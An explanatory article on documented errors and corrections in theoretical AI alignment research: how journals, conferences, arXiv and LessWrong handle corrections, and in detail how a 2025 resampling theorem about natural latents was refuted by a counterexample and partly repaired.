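# Documented errors, retractions and corrections in theoretical alignment results

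## What counts as an error in alignment theory, and how corrections are published

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Much of the work is experimental, meaning that researchers train a model and measure what it does. Theoretical researchers support their claims with proofs, formal models or mathematical arguments, which lets them reason about systems that nobody has built.

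A theoretical result can be a theorem, which follows by deduction from stated assumptions. It can also be a formal model, a simplified mathematical situation solved in order to learn something about real systems, such as a game between a robot and a person who holds its off switch. Some well-known claims in the field are arguments that apply a theorem from economics, control theory or the theory of computation to AI. The theorem may be decades old and undisputed, but the step from it to AI is argued in ordinary prose.

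Critics, and sometimes the authors themselves, have found faults in at least seven bodies of work in alignment theory: natural latents (summary variables with two special statistical properties), circuits in superposition (many computations that share one neural network), the power-seeking theorems, coherence arguments (which start from consistent preferences), the good regulator theorem of 1970, the optimality of AIXI (an idealized mathematical model of a learning agent), and formal models of corrigibility (an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown).

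### Four kinds of fault

Suppose a mathematician publishes a correct proof that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a perimeter of 40 metres. Two neighbouring sides of such a rectangle add up to 20 metres, so their lengths are 10 + d and 10 − d for some number d. The area is (10 + d)(10 − d) = 100 − d², which is largest when d is zero and the rectangle is a 10-by-10 square. Small changes to the statement, the proof or the use of this result can produce each of the four faults.

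A false theorem is a stated result that a counterexample refutes. For example, it is true that the square encloses the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, but false that it does so of all shapes. A circle with a circumference of 40 metres encloses about 127 square metres, while a square with the same perimeter encloses only 100. An author who had published the false version could correct it by narrowing the statement to rectangles.

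A proof gap is a step that does not follow, whether or not the result is true. Suppose a mathematician correctly states that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a perimeter of 40, but proves it by listing only the rectangles with whole-number sides, from 1 by 19 to 10 by 10, and observing that the areas rise from 19 to 100. The list leaves out rectangles such as 9.5 by 10.5. The theorem is true, but a reader who spots the gap does not know that yet. The result remains open until someone supplies a better proof or finds a counterexample.

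Overreading means claiming that a true theorem shows more than it does. Both authors and readers can do this. A gardening writer who cites the theorem as proof that square beds give the largest harvest has overread it, because the theorem concerns only area, and harvests also depend on light and soil. The mathematician has nothing to correct unless she made the same claim in her abstract.

The last fault is assumption failure, in which a result is valid but its premises do not hold in the situation it was meant to describe. The theorem assumes that the 40 metres of fence go round all four sides. A gardener whose plot backs onto a long wall has to fence only three. His best rectangle is 10 by 20, with the wall along a long side. It encloses 200 square metres, while a square made with the same fence would enclose about 178. Assumption failure is easy to confuse with overreading, but checking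 the premises distinguishes them. Expecting a good crop from the theorem is overreading, because a vegetable bed may meet all its conditions and still yield little, whereas using the theorem for the plot by the wall is assumption failure, because one side needs no fence.

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how machine learning handles errors, discusses a formula that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a second model picks the best one. The researchers stated that the KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the model's ordinary answers and the selected ones is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Later authors showed that this expression is only an upper bound, and a loose one. For example, a model that always gives the same answer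 will also give that answer after selection, so the true divergence is 0, but for n = 2 the formula yields about 0.19. The equality was a false theorem, and replacing "equals" with "at most" corrects it. Other researchers had meanwhile used the formula to study what happens when a model is optimised too hard against a reward model, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no one who had checked whether the correction changes those results.

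The same paper contains a case of assumption failure. Several widely cited papers predicted that generative models would degrade badly as they trained on the output of earlier models. That conclusion follows if each new model trains only on output from the most recent generation, but later papers found little or no degradation when models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data. Schaeffer and colleagues are not neutral on this point, because at least five of them (Schaeffer, Kazdan, Gerstgrasser, Koyejo and Donoho) also worked on those later papers. Mathematics cannot settle this dispute the way a counterexample settles whether a theorem is false, because whether an assumption is realistic is a judgement about the world, on which competent people can disagree.

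A few cases are harder to classify. In 2022 a prize-winning paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered a proof that a way of compressing training data protects privacy. Critics replied that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the conclusion. Such a proof can be sound and still establish only what it already assumes, so presenting it as evidence of privacy comes closest to overreading. A claim can also be too vague to be wrong. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained that InstaHide's inventors called their method private without defining privacy, so no attack could count as breaking it.

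### States, rewards and utilities

Several of the alignment cases model decision-making as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state, which depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy obtains the highest possible expected reward.

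A delivery robot must choose between two routes. The short lane is icy, and the robot falls with probability 0.2 and otherwise delivers the parcel on time. The long road is safe, but the parcel arrives late. The reward is 10 for a parcel on time, 7 for a late one and 0 for a fall. The short lane has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is more than 7, so the optimal policy is to take the short lane. If the designer raises the reward for a late parcel to 9 and changes nothing else, the optimal policy is to take the long road.

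The condition about the current state affects what the state must include. If every fall damaged a wheel and made the next fall more likely, the robot's position would no longer determine the probabilities, so the modeller would have to include the condition of the wheels in the state. When rewards arrive over many steps, the modeller adds them up, usually after reducing the later ones by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1.

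None of these definitions involves training. An optimal policy is the best rule for the given rewards, whether or not a learning algorithm would find it. A theorem about optimal policies therefore needs a further argument before it applies to a trained system.

Economists and philosophers more often describe choice with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, as in the icy lane calculation. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The absolute size of the numbers has no meaning, since doubling every utility or adding 5 to each doesn't change any choices. An agent fits this description if its choices match those of a maximiser, even if it doesn't calculate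 or represent utilities internally.

### What each venue offers for correction

Alignment theorists publish in journals, at conferences, on the preprint server arXiv, and on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. A correction notice is a visible statement on the original document that something in it is wrong or has been narrowed. These venues differ a good deal in who can attach a notice and where readers would see it.

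Journals have the most formal correction procedures. An editor can publish an erratum or corrigendum, which corrects a specific mistake, or can retract the article, if necessary against its authors' wishes. Many journals follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advised in its *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) that retraction is usually inappropriate if the main findings remain reliable and a correction could deal with the errors. By that standard, a false lemma that is easy to repair calls for an erratum. COPE has since replaced those guidelines. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the committee wants editors to publish a retraction notice as soon as possible once they are convinced that an article is seriously flawed. If resolving a credible concern will take several months, they should publish an "expression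 of concern" to warn readers in the meantime. They may also credit the outsider who found the problem. COPE set no deadline, and much of the new detail concerns fraud rather than honest mistakes in proofs.

The two large computing societies, ACM and IEEE, do not change the original text of a published paper to correct an error. Under its *Publications Policy on the Withdrawal, Correction, Retraction, and Removal of Works*, ACM accepts correction requests only from a work's authors, and neither of its two main types of correction replaces the published version. It puts errata on the work's citation page, so a reader who has only the PDF may never see them. IEEE said in a reply reproduced in the statistics blog post *IEEE's refusal to issue corrections* (2020) that it treats conference proceedings as a "snapshot" of what the organisers distributed at the time and has no mechanism for correcting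 them. Authors are free to correct mistakes in a later paper.

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the largest of these generally have no way to attach an erratum and no power to force a withdrawal. Their paper, published in the NeurIPS position-paper track, proposes a dedicated track for refutations. NeurIPS's own rules mostly support their claim. Its *Main Track Handbook* (2026) allows authors to make minor changes for a short period after the conference and lets the organisers revoke a paper's publication status for ethics violations, but a wrong proof is not an ethics violation. The claim is somewhat too strong for ICML, whose proceedings appear in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR). PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* allow an author to change a published PDF by getting the volume editor's permission and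 submitting the change through the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub keeps a record of the change, but someone reading the new PDF will learn of the error only if the author mentions it there. ICLR permits public comments on submissions, though Schaeffer and colleagues consider these hard to find and of little weight.

Authors correct their own papers on arXiv. Any change to the text creates a new version with a new date, and the old versions stay public. *To replace an article* says that authors should describe the change in the comments field, for example "Revised argument in section 3, results unchanged". This is a request rather than a strict rule, so an author can replace a false theorem without mentioning it. If a paper is beyond repair, its author can withdraw it. *Withdrawing an article* explains that the author must give a reason, which arXiv displays publicly on a new version that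 has no PDF. The earlier full text remains available under a banner announcing the withdrawal. Authors who intend to fix a paper should post a replacement instead. Readers can cite the exact version that contained an error by adding its version number to the paper's identifier, as described in *Submission Version Availability*.

The team behind LessWrong, a community blog dating from 2009, launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 as a more selective site for alignment researchers, using the same software and database. In the Forum's list of frequently asked questions, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the team says immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality" suit a young field better than journals do. Members, who numbered between 50 and 100 in 2021, post without review. The team tells non-members to expect a decision on their posts within three days. In the meantime,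 the posts are public on LessWrong, where their authors can edit them.

The list of questions includes no procedure for corrections, so they depend on habit. An author can change the title, put a note at the top, rewrite the faulty passage, answer in the comments or write a follow-up post. A critic can comment directly beneath the claim, faster than any journal allows, but the comment becomes a correction notice only if the author acts on it. LessWrong has had a retract button for comments that strikes the text through but leaves it legible. *New versions of posts in Map and Territory*, by a LessWrong developer, also describes a revision history in which an icon beside the date opens earlier versions and a major change marks old comments as outdated. At that time it covered the posts from two books, and the developer planned to extend it to all users.

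### Measuring the lag

Lag is the time from a claim's earliest public version, including a preprint, to the first public description of its fault. The description may come from anyone, including the author, and may be a comment but not a private email. A later repair or correction notice does not change the lag. If the rectangle paper came out as a preprint in March 2020, a commenter pointed to the circle in June, and the journal printed an erratum the following February, the lag is three months.

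When a theorem is overread, the lag starts with the first exaggerated claim, which may come fifty years after the theorem. When the fault is disputed, the lag ends with the first public statement of the objection, even though the objection may turn out to be mistaken. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues mention researchers who published a refutation of a method for making image classifiers robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims.

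Collections of such cases cannot give an error rate, because they contain only errors that somebody detected and wrote up, and people check famous results more closely than obscure ones. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a researcher who found that a new optimiser appeared better because its competitor was badly tuned, but who documented this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. Counts of withdrawn papers are also incomplete. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) assembled over 14,000 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, but this collection omits errors that authors fixed by posting a replacement.

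## Natural latents: the 2025 bound that a counterexample refuted

Two people can make identical predictions about the world and explain them with quite different concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous. It matters for interpreting neural networks, because a network may make the same predictions as a person while using internal variables that match no human concept. John Wentworth and David Lorell, alignment researchers who publish mostly on LessWrong, look for conditions that guarantee a translation between different sets of concepts. They call the variables that meet these conditions natural latents. According to *The Plan*, a progress report on their research, the subject took up most of 2023 and 2024.

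A latent variable, or latent, is something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of everything they can both observe but may use different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

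Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it ten times, then ten times more. Alice explains the results by which kind of coin was drawn. Bob has never heard of the two kinds and thinks about where the coin's centre of gravity lies. They predict the flips equally well.

A latent is natural if it has two properties, mediation and redundancy, and Alice's has both. Mediation means that once someone knows the kind of coin, the first batch of flips doesn't help them predict the second. Redundancy means that either batch alone is enough to work out the latent. Here the majority result in either batch identifies the kind of coin correctly more than 998 times in 1,000.

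Alice can translate because Bob's latent must also be a mediator if it explains everything the two batches have in common. Both batches reveal the kind of coin, so Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, only natural latents give Alice this guarantee. Bob is free to use any mediator, and the first batch of flips is itself a mediator, because someone who already knows it can't learn anything more about it from the second. If Alice's latent is a function of every mediator, it is therefore a function of the first batch and, by the same argument, of the second, which makes it redundant.

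Another example in the paper is a gas in a sealed container. Any small region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of distant regions are nearly independent given the temperature. Hardly any interesting latent satisfies the conditions exactly, so a theorem that held only in the exact case would be of little use. Much of Wentworth and Lorell's work goes into showing that small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the conclusion. The refuted theorem was a claim of this kind.

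### Measuring how far a latent falls short

Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors with the KL divergence. If P is the true distribution and Q is a model that stands in for it, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. Suppose a coin is fair and the model gives heads a probability of 0.9. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the coin really lands heads 90% of the time and the model treats it as fair, the divergence is about 0.37. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

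KL divergence has no upper limit because it depends on the ratios between probabilities, which can be very large even when the difference between them is tiny. For example, if an outcome occurs once in a thousand trials and the model assigns it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it adds 0.22 to the divergence, although the two probabilities differ by less than 0.001.

Call the two batches of flips X₁ and X₂ and the latent Λ. To find the mediation error, one builds a second distribution in which X₁ and X₂ are forced to be independent given Λ, and takes the KL divergence between the true distribution and this substitute. Redundancy comes in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form, which Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic, requires only that X₁ alone tells you about as much about Λ as both batches together, and likewise for X₂. This gives two errors:

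E₁ = D(P[X₁,X₂,Λ] ‖ P[X₁,X₂] P[Λ|X₁])

E₂ = D(P[X₁,X₂,Λ] ‖ P[X₁,X₂] P[Λ|X₂])

E₁ is the cost of relying on X₁ alone to predict the latent, and E₂ is the cost of relying on X₂ alone.

The stronger form, deterministic redundancy, requires each batch to determine the latent Λ almost completely. Its errors are the conditional entropies H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), which measure the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one batch.

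Suppose Alice redefines her latent as the kind of coin together with the result of rolling a die in another room. The flips carry no information about the die, so E₁ and E₂ stay the same, and mediation still holds. Her latent is as good as before by the stochastic standard, but it is poor by the deterministic standard because the die result can't be determined from the flips. A stochastic natural latent is therefore not always a deterministic one, though every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic.

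The paper includes a calculation with deterministic redundancy. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the majority result, then does the same again. Before the first flip, she considers every possible bias equally likely. The two majorities usually agree, but they can differ if the coin is close to fair, so someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first majority. The translation theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

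Wentworth and Lorell found deterministic latents simpler to work with, but stochastic ones cover more cases and are easier to look for in data. They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with a small error, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. In spring 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

### Earlier checks on the programme

Natural latents are part of a research programme on natural abstractions, which starts from the idea that many different minds will arrive at the same high-level concepts because the world's structure favours them. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the programme in 2023. They criticised its imprecision and noted that its theorems describe what information an abstraction contains but not how a mind would encode it. They found it plausible that a theory of abstraction would help formalise human values, but were less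 sure that alignment researchers need one. Wentworth replied that he had a lot of evidence for a rough version of the idea that minds converge on the same concepts, though not necessarily evidence that outsiders could assess, and that he was still working out the details.

None of this refuted a theorem. By 2025 Wentworth and Lorell were stating their results with explicit assumptions and numerical bounds that critics could test.

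Wentworth himself published a more damaging result in 2024, in a post about what he called tiny mixtures. The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. His counterexample shows that if their predictions differ even slightly, their latents can differ greatly. It uses a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, and each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is then about 50 bits in either direction. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because, on his view, input and output have nothing in common. Both latents satisfy their conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

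Fifty bits is a substantial disagreement, but each additional bit allows a message twice as long at the same level of error, so no bound proportional to the KL divergence can hold.

This is a warning about assumption failure. The translation theorem is still true, but it requires exact agreement, which two real agents would seldom have, and near agreement is not enough. The September 2025 paper therefore still assumes exact agreement on the observations, and claims robustness only to errors in mediation and redundancy. The tiny-mixtures example depends on events with a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, and the counterexample to the following year's theorem relies on similarly improbable events.

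### The theorem of 21 August 2025

johnswentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, announced a theorem that they hoped would lead to the conjecture (johnswentworth is Wentworth's name on the forum). It concerns a procedure called resampling. One starts with a latent Λ, looks only at X₂, and draws a new latent Λ′ at random with the probabilities P[Λ|X₂]. In the coin example, someone who has seen only the second batch names a kind of coin at random, in proportion to how likely the flips make each kind. After nine heads and one tail, this person will almost certainly name the 90% coin.

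The draw does not use X₁, so X₁ adds no information about Λ′ once X₂ is known, and the new latent's E₂ is exactly zero. According to the theorem, if E₁ and E₂ are both at most ε for the original latent, then E₁ is at most 9ε for the resampled one. The only other assumption is that every combination of values has a probability above zero.

Intuitively, if each batch contains nearly all the available information about the latent, then a latent drawn from one batch should behave much like the original. The post describes the claim as "surprisingly tricky to prove" and offers a three-step proof.

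The errors in the theorem can be scaled down by replacing Λ with a new variable Γ that equals Λ with probability p and otherwise takes a fixed value that reveals nothing. This multiplies every error by exactly p. If the theorem failed for some distribution with large errors, it would also fail for one with errors as small as you like, so it is enough to prove the theorem for arbitrarily small errors.

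Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, commented early on that this step "feels like magic" and that he was suspicious of it, though the rest of the proof made sense to him. Wentworth replied that he had come across it while trying ways to transform one latent into another. The algebra in this step is correct.

KL divergence is awkward to work with, partly because it does not obey the triangle inequality. Small divergences from P to Q and from Q to R do not guarantee a small one from P to R. The proof therefore sets δ = √P − √Q for each outcome and writes the KL divergence as a series in powers of δ. The first-order terms sum to Σδ², and the second-order terms contribute the same amount, so the divergence equals 2Σδ² plus terms of third order and above. Σδ² is the squared Hellinger distance. The Hellinger distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the points √P and √Q,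 so it obeys the triangle inequality. A known inequality guarantees that it goes to zero along with the KL divergence. The proof concludes that the higher-order terms can be dropped for small enough errors.

**Using Euclidean geometry.** With real distances available, the proof goes from the distribution of the latent given X₂ to the distribution of the resampled latent given X₁ in three hops:

- from P[Λ|X₂] to P[Λ|X₁,X₂], which the assumption about E₂ keeps short;
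- from P[Λ|X₁,X₂] to P[Λ|X₁], which the assumption about E₁ keeps short;
- from P[Λ|X₁] to P[Λ′|X₁], where Jensen's inequality shows that averaging over X₂ cannot lengthen the distance in the first hop.

Each of the three steps has an average length of at most √(ε/2), so their total length is at most 3√(ε/2) on average. Squaring this bound and doubling it gives 9ε.

The authors also tested the result numerically, using an optimiser to search for distributions with the largest possible error after resampling. The largest error found was about 8ε, close to the proven bound but not above it. They suspected that the true factor was nearer 4, since one of the hops looked avoidable, and left the improvement for later.

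### How the next day's proof relied on it

On 22 August, Wentworth and Lorell published what they took to be a proof of the conjecture and declared the bounty closed. They started with any stochastic natural latent whose errors are at most ε and resampled it so that one redundancy error became zero. They then used the new theorem to argue that the other two errors stayed small.

The theorem applies directly to redundancy. For mediation, resampling X₁ given X₂ produces exactly the same joint distribution as resampling Λ given X₂. Applying the theorem with X₁ as the latent bounds the mediation error by 9ε.

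In the rest of the argument, they search for latents for which no error can be reduced without increasing another. They show that if such a latent has one redundancy error of exactly zero, its values fall into groups that can be merged without increasing any error, and the merged latent is a function of the observations, so it is deterministic. But the size of its errors depends entirely on the resampled latent at the start. Without the factor of 9, the search could begin from a latent with large errors, and the later steps would not guarantee small ones.

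So when the resampling theorem failed, it left a gap in the proof of this second result but did not refute the conjecture, because a good deterministic latent might still exist where resampling does not lead to one.

### Where the expansion breaks down

Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the fault while working through the theorem for a project at Dovetail, an alignment research group. They explained it with a two-outcome example in a comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*.

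Let P give the first outcome a probability of zp and Q give it zq, with the rest of the probability on the second outcome. Shrinking z towards zero imitates the scaling in the first step of the proof. The difference δ = √(zp) − √(zq) then goes to zero, just as the proof requires. But the series is really a series in δ divided by √P, which for the first outcome is

(√(zp) − √(zq)) / √(zp) = 1 − √(q/p).

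This ratio does not depend on z, because scaling shrinks the probability and the difference by the same factor. If q is a hundredth of p, the ratio is 0.9 at every scale. The third-order term is two-thirds of this ratio times the second-order term before cancellation, so it never becomes small by comparison.

If P gives the first outcome a probability of 0.01 and Q gives it 0.0001, the KL divergence is 0.0362, while the approximation 2Σδ² gives 0.0162. Dividing both probabilities by ten thousand reduces the divergence to about 3.62 millionths and the approximation to 1.62 millionths. Both are tiny, but the approximation is still too small by a factor of about 2.2. Lowering only Q's probability makes the discrepancy worse, because the logarithm in the KL divergence keeps growing while the Hellinger distance levels off.

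The authors at first thought the fault might be repairable. They pointed out that the whole series is multiplied by P, so the third-order term does go to zero. But the second-order term is also multiplied by P and goes to zero equally fast. Later in the thread they agreed that the approximation requires Q/P to be close to 1, and that scaling down the errors does not ensure this.

Careful readers could easily miss the error because scaling is valid and the second-order expansion is a standard tool that works whenever two distributions assign nearly the same probability to each outcome. The proof assumed strictly positive distributions and justified combining the two steps on the grounds that KL divergence is smooth for such distributions. But a strictly positive probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, and KL divergence curves more sharply as probabilities approach zero. The proof needed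 the probabilities to stay a fixed distance from zero, and the scaling step pushed them towards it.

### The counterexamples

The invalid expansion alone showed only that the proof had a gap, but Gillen and Harwood had already found a counterexample to the bound. For one distribution, resampling multiplied the larger of the two original errors by more than 10, while the theorem allowed a factor of at most 9. This counterexample led them to go back and look for a mistake in the proof.

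A factor slightly above 10 left open the possibility of a weaker theorem, with 20 or 100 in place of 9. Gillen and Harwood initially hoped to prove something like this. But when they let the smallest probabilities in their example go to zero and increased another parameter, the bound failed more and more severely. In one test they used probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹. The discussion also produced a family of distributions in which the ratio goes to infinity, so no constant factor can make the theorem true under its original assumptions.

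A simpler distribution than theirs shows how this happens. Suppose a building has two smoke detectors. Both go off with a very small probability s, only detector 2 goes off with the same probability, and otherwise both stay silent. Let X₁ and X₂ be the states of the two detectors, and let Λ record whether detector 1 has gone off.

Detector 1 determines Λ, so E₁ is zero. Detector 2 almost determines Λ. If detector 2 is silent, detector 1 is too. Detector 2 goes off with probability 2s, and in that case detector 1 has also gone off half the time, so E₂ is 2s ln 2, or about 1.39s.

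Now resample the latent from detector 2. When detector 2 is silent, Λ′ says "silent", and when it goes off, Λ′ depends on the toss of a fair coin. Someone who can see only that detector 1 is silent will give Λ′ = "alarm" a probability of about s/2. If detector 2 has gone off, the correct probability is one half, which is 1/s times greater. KL divergence charges for the logarithm of that ratio. The new E₁ comes to about (s/2)(ln(1/s) + 0.31), and dividing it by the original error of 1.39s gives the factor by which resampling has increased the error:

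| Probability s | Error after resampling ÷ original error |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10.1 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 25.0 |

The factor grows without limit as s shrinks, though only logarithmically. It passes 9 when s falls below about 2 in 100 billion. The example as described gives some combinations zero probability, which the theorem excludes, but replacing those zeros with probabilities far smaller than s changes the errors negligibly.

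Wentworth and Lorell had claimed a bound for every strictly positive distribution. They had a reason to want one that general, since nothing limits how small the probabilities become in the intermediate steps of a proof that moves from one latent to another. Still, such improbable events may not matter in practice for many uses of natural latents, and a theorem that excluded them might be good enough.

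### How both teams almost dismissed the evidence

Before they published, Wentworth and Lorell found counterexamples in their numerical searches but attributed them to numerical error. Like the ones Gillen and Harwood later reported, these distributions put almost all the probability on one outcome. The suspicion was reasonable because computers normally store numbers to about 16 significant digits, and subtracting nearly equal quantities can lose most of them. An apparent violation that occurs only at extremely small probabilities therefore looks like a rounding problem, especially to someone who believes he has proved that no real violation exists.

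Gillen and Harwood made the same assumption. They had checked the proof carefully and were confident in every step, and they were running numerical tests only to look for evidence of a tighter bound before trying to prove one. When the ratios came out too high, one of them spent a full day looking for a bug in the code. They then repeated the calculation in SymPy, a symbolic mathematics program that can treat probabilities as exact or compute with many more digits, and the violation remained. A participant in the thread noticed that SymPy occasionally lost precision without warning, but Gillen and Harwood could also check the result algebraically by deriving a formula for the limit of the ratio and seeing that it grew.

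Two careful readings of the proof had missed the fault, and a calculation meant to improve the result exposed it. This was possible because the theorem was stated in full, with a specific number. A ratio of 10 would not have contradicted a vaguer claim that resampling preserves redundancy "to a good approximation".

The comment appeared in mid-October 2025. Lorell wrote on 31 October that Gillen and Harwood had shown them the error about two weeks earlier. That was about eight weeks after the theorem's publication on 21 August.

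The authors quickly replied in public that they would spend the day checking the claim, and they posted numbered updates beneath it as they went. In Update 0 they defended the third-order term and admitted that they had seen similar counterexamples. In Update 1 they accepted that there was a problem and thanked the critics. By Update 3 they were "now >80%" confident that the flaw was fundamental and fatal for "a pretty big chunk" of their theory, and had begun to question whether KL divergence was the right way to measure errors in latents. In later updates they tried a different measure, tested a new conjecture, found that its most general form was false, and proved a narrower inequality with some help from a language model.

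An estimate of more than 80% is unusually frank for a correction, but it was a judgement about how much of the theory depended on the bound, made within days of the discovery. Not everyone in the thread shared it. One of the two critics spent much of a week looking for counterexamples to the conjecture itself, comparing the best stochastic latent with the best deterministic one for particular distributions. The deterministic error was never more than twice the stochastic error, and he and his colleague expected the conjecture could be rescued. His search was partly manual and covered only small examples, so it is limited evidence, especially since a numerical search had already failed to show that the earlier theorem was false.

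### Whether the September paper depends on the false theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's paper *Natural Latents* is dated 5 September 2025, two weeks after the resampling theorem and several weeks before that theorem was refuted. A reader who learns of the error may reasonably wonder whether it also invalidates the paper's translation theorem.

Wentworth and Lorell's paper does not rely on the false theorem. They define redundancy by the deterministic condition, which limits the entropy of the latent given each observation. They prove the translation theorem with a few rules for combining diagrams of probability distributions, which they derive in the appendices directly from the properties of KL divergence and entropy. They never resample a latent or replace a KL divergence with a Hellinger distance in the proofs. The paper's central claim also predates the false theorem. A version dated 17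 March 2025 already stated that the natural latent conditions guarantee translation and are the most general conditions that do so.

The error affects how widely the theorem applies. When the authors announced their proof of the conjecture in August, they said they expected to largely abandon stochastic latents and rewrite an earlier paper in terms of deterministic ones. If the conjecture had been proved, this change would have lost little generality, because every situation with a good stochastic latent would also have had a good deterministic one. Without a proof, the September theorem was still correct, but it might have covered fewer situations than the authors had reason to think when they wrote it.

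Harwood reported in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that, after refuting the bound, he and Gillen were still trying to prove the conjecture that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one that is almost as good. Lorell published a partial repair in a post on 31 October, and a full proof followed in 2026.

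## Natural latents: the partial repair of 2025 and the machine-checked proof of 2026

After the counterexamples of October 2025, Wentworth and Lorell still had two claims to salvage, the resampling theorem and the conjecture that a good stochastic natural latent always implies a comparable deterministic one. On 31 October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the theorem that uses a different measure of error. The conjecture remained open until August 2026.

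Wentworth and Lorell wanted deterministic latents because they are nearly unique. An earlier forum post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, proves that any two such latents for the same observations approximately determine each other. Stochastic latents lack this property, since Alice and Bob could each add a private die roll to theirs.

### Resampling under the Jensen-Shannon divergence

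Lorell replaced the KL divergence D with the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares two distributions U and V with their average M = (U + V)/2:

JS(U‖V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M).

If a fair coin toss decides whether a sample is drawn from U or V, the JS divergence is the information that the sample gives about the toss. It therefore never exceeds one bit, or about 0.69 in the natural logarithms used here. M gives each outcome at least half the probability that U or V gives it, so the ratios inside the logarithms never exceed 2. For the once-in-a-thousand outcome that a model gave a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, switching to the JS divergence lowers the value from 0.22 to 0.00035.

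The square root of the JS divergence also satisfies the triangle inequality, so Lorell did not need the approximation that had invalidated the first proof.

Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the JS errors in predicting the latent Λ from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and let ε₃ be the mediation error. Let Γ be a new latent drawn using only X₁, with distribution P[Λ|X₁]. Lorell's theorem states that Γ's first error is zero and its other two are each at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃). The same holds with X₁ and X₂ swapped.

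The first error is zero because the draw does not use X₂. Lorell's proof bounds the second error with the same three hops as the refuted proof, but with the two batches exchanged. The hops have average lengths of at most √ε₁, √ε₂ and √ε₁, so the second error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². A similar argument bounds the mediation error by (2√ε₁ + √ε₃)². The factor of 5 comes from a standard inequality, (2√a + √b)² ≤ 5(a + b), which makes the result easier to state but looser. If all three original errors equal ε, the sharper bounds both equal 9ε, which matches the factor of 9 that Wentworth and Lorell first claimed.

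The smoke-detector counterexample to the KL theorem does not work when error is measured with JS divergence. If s is again the small probability that both detectors go off, redrawing the latent from detector 2 slightly lowers the JS error, from about 0.43s to about 0.39s.

The new theorem, which uses JS divergence, is a different claim from the one that failed. A small KL divergence guarantees a small JS divergence, but KL divergence can be arbitrarily large even when JS divergence is small, so a latent can be nearly natural by the JS standard and far from natural by the KL standard. Wentworth and Lorell had built almost all their earlier work on KL divergence, and they would have to re-prove their other results to use the new theorem there. Lorell didn't know whether they should switch, and wanted a better reason for choosing a measure than that it made a proof work. One commenter objected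 that KL divergence has a definite meaning, the information lost when a false distribution is used to model a true one, and that anyone who wishes it were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool. Another asked how to apply this meaning to degrees of belief, where neither distribution is the true one.

Wentworth and Lorell did prove a narrower result for KL during the October discussion. If one alters the true distribution so that X₁ alone predicts the latent, and then alters the result so that X₂ alone predicts it, the KL divergence from the original to the final distribution is at most the sum of the divergences produced by making each change separately. This bound weights every outcome by its original probability. The refuted theorem needed weights from the resampled distribution, which can include outcomes that had zero probability in the original. In the smoke detector example, the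 original latent never indicates an alarm when detector 1 is silent, but the resampled one sometimes does.

### Gillen and Harwood's work on the conjecture

Gillen and Harwood kept working on the conjecture in its original KL form. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), they started from deterministic latents that exist for any pair of variables. A constant latent has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the mutual information I(X₁;X₂), the amount each variable reveals about the other. This error is small when the variables are nearly independent. A latent that copies X₂ mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X₂|X₁), the uncertainty about X₂ that remains once X₁ is known, which is small when the variables are nearly identical.

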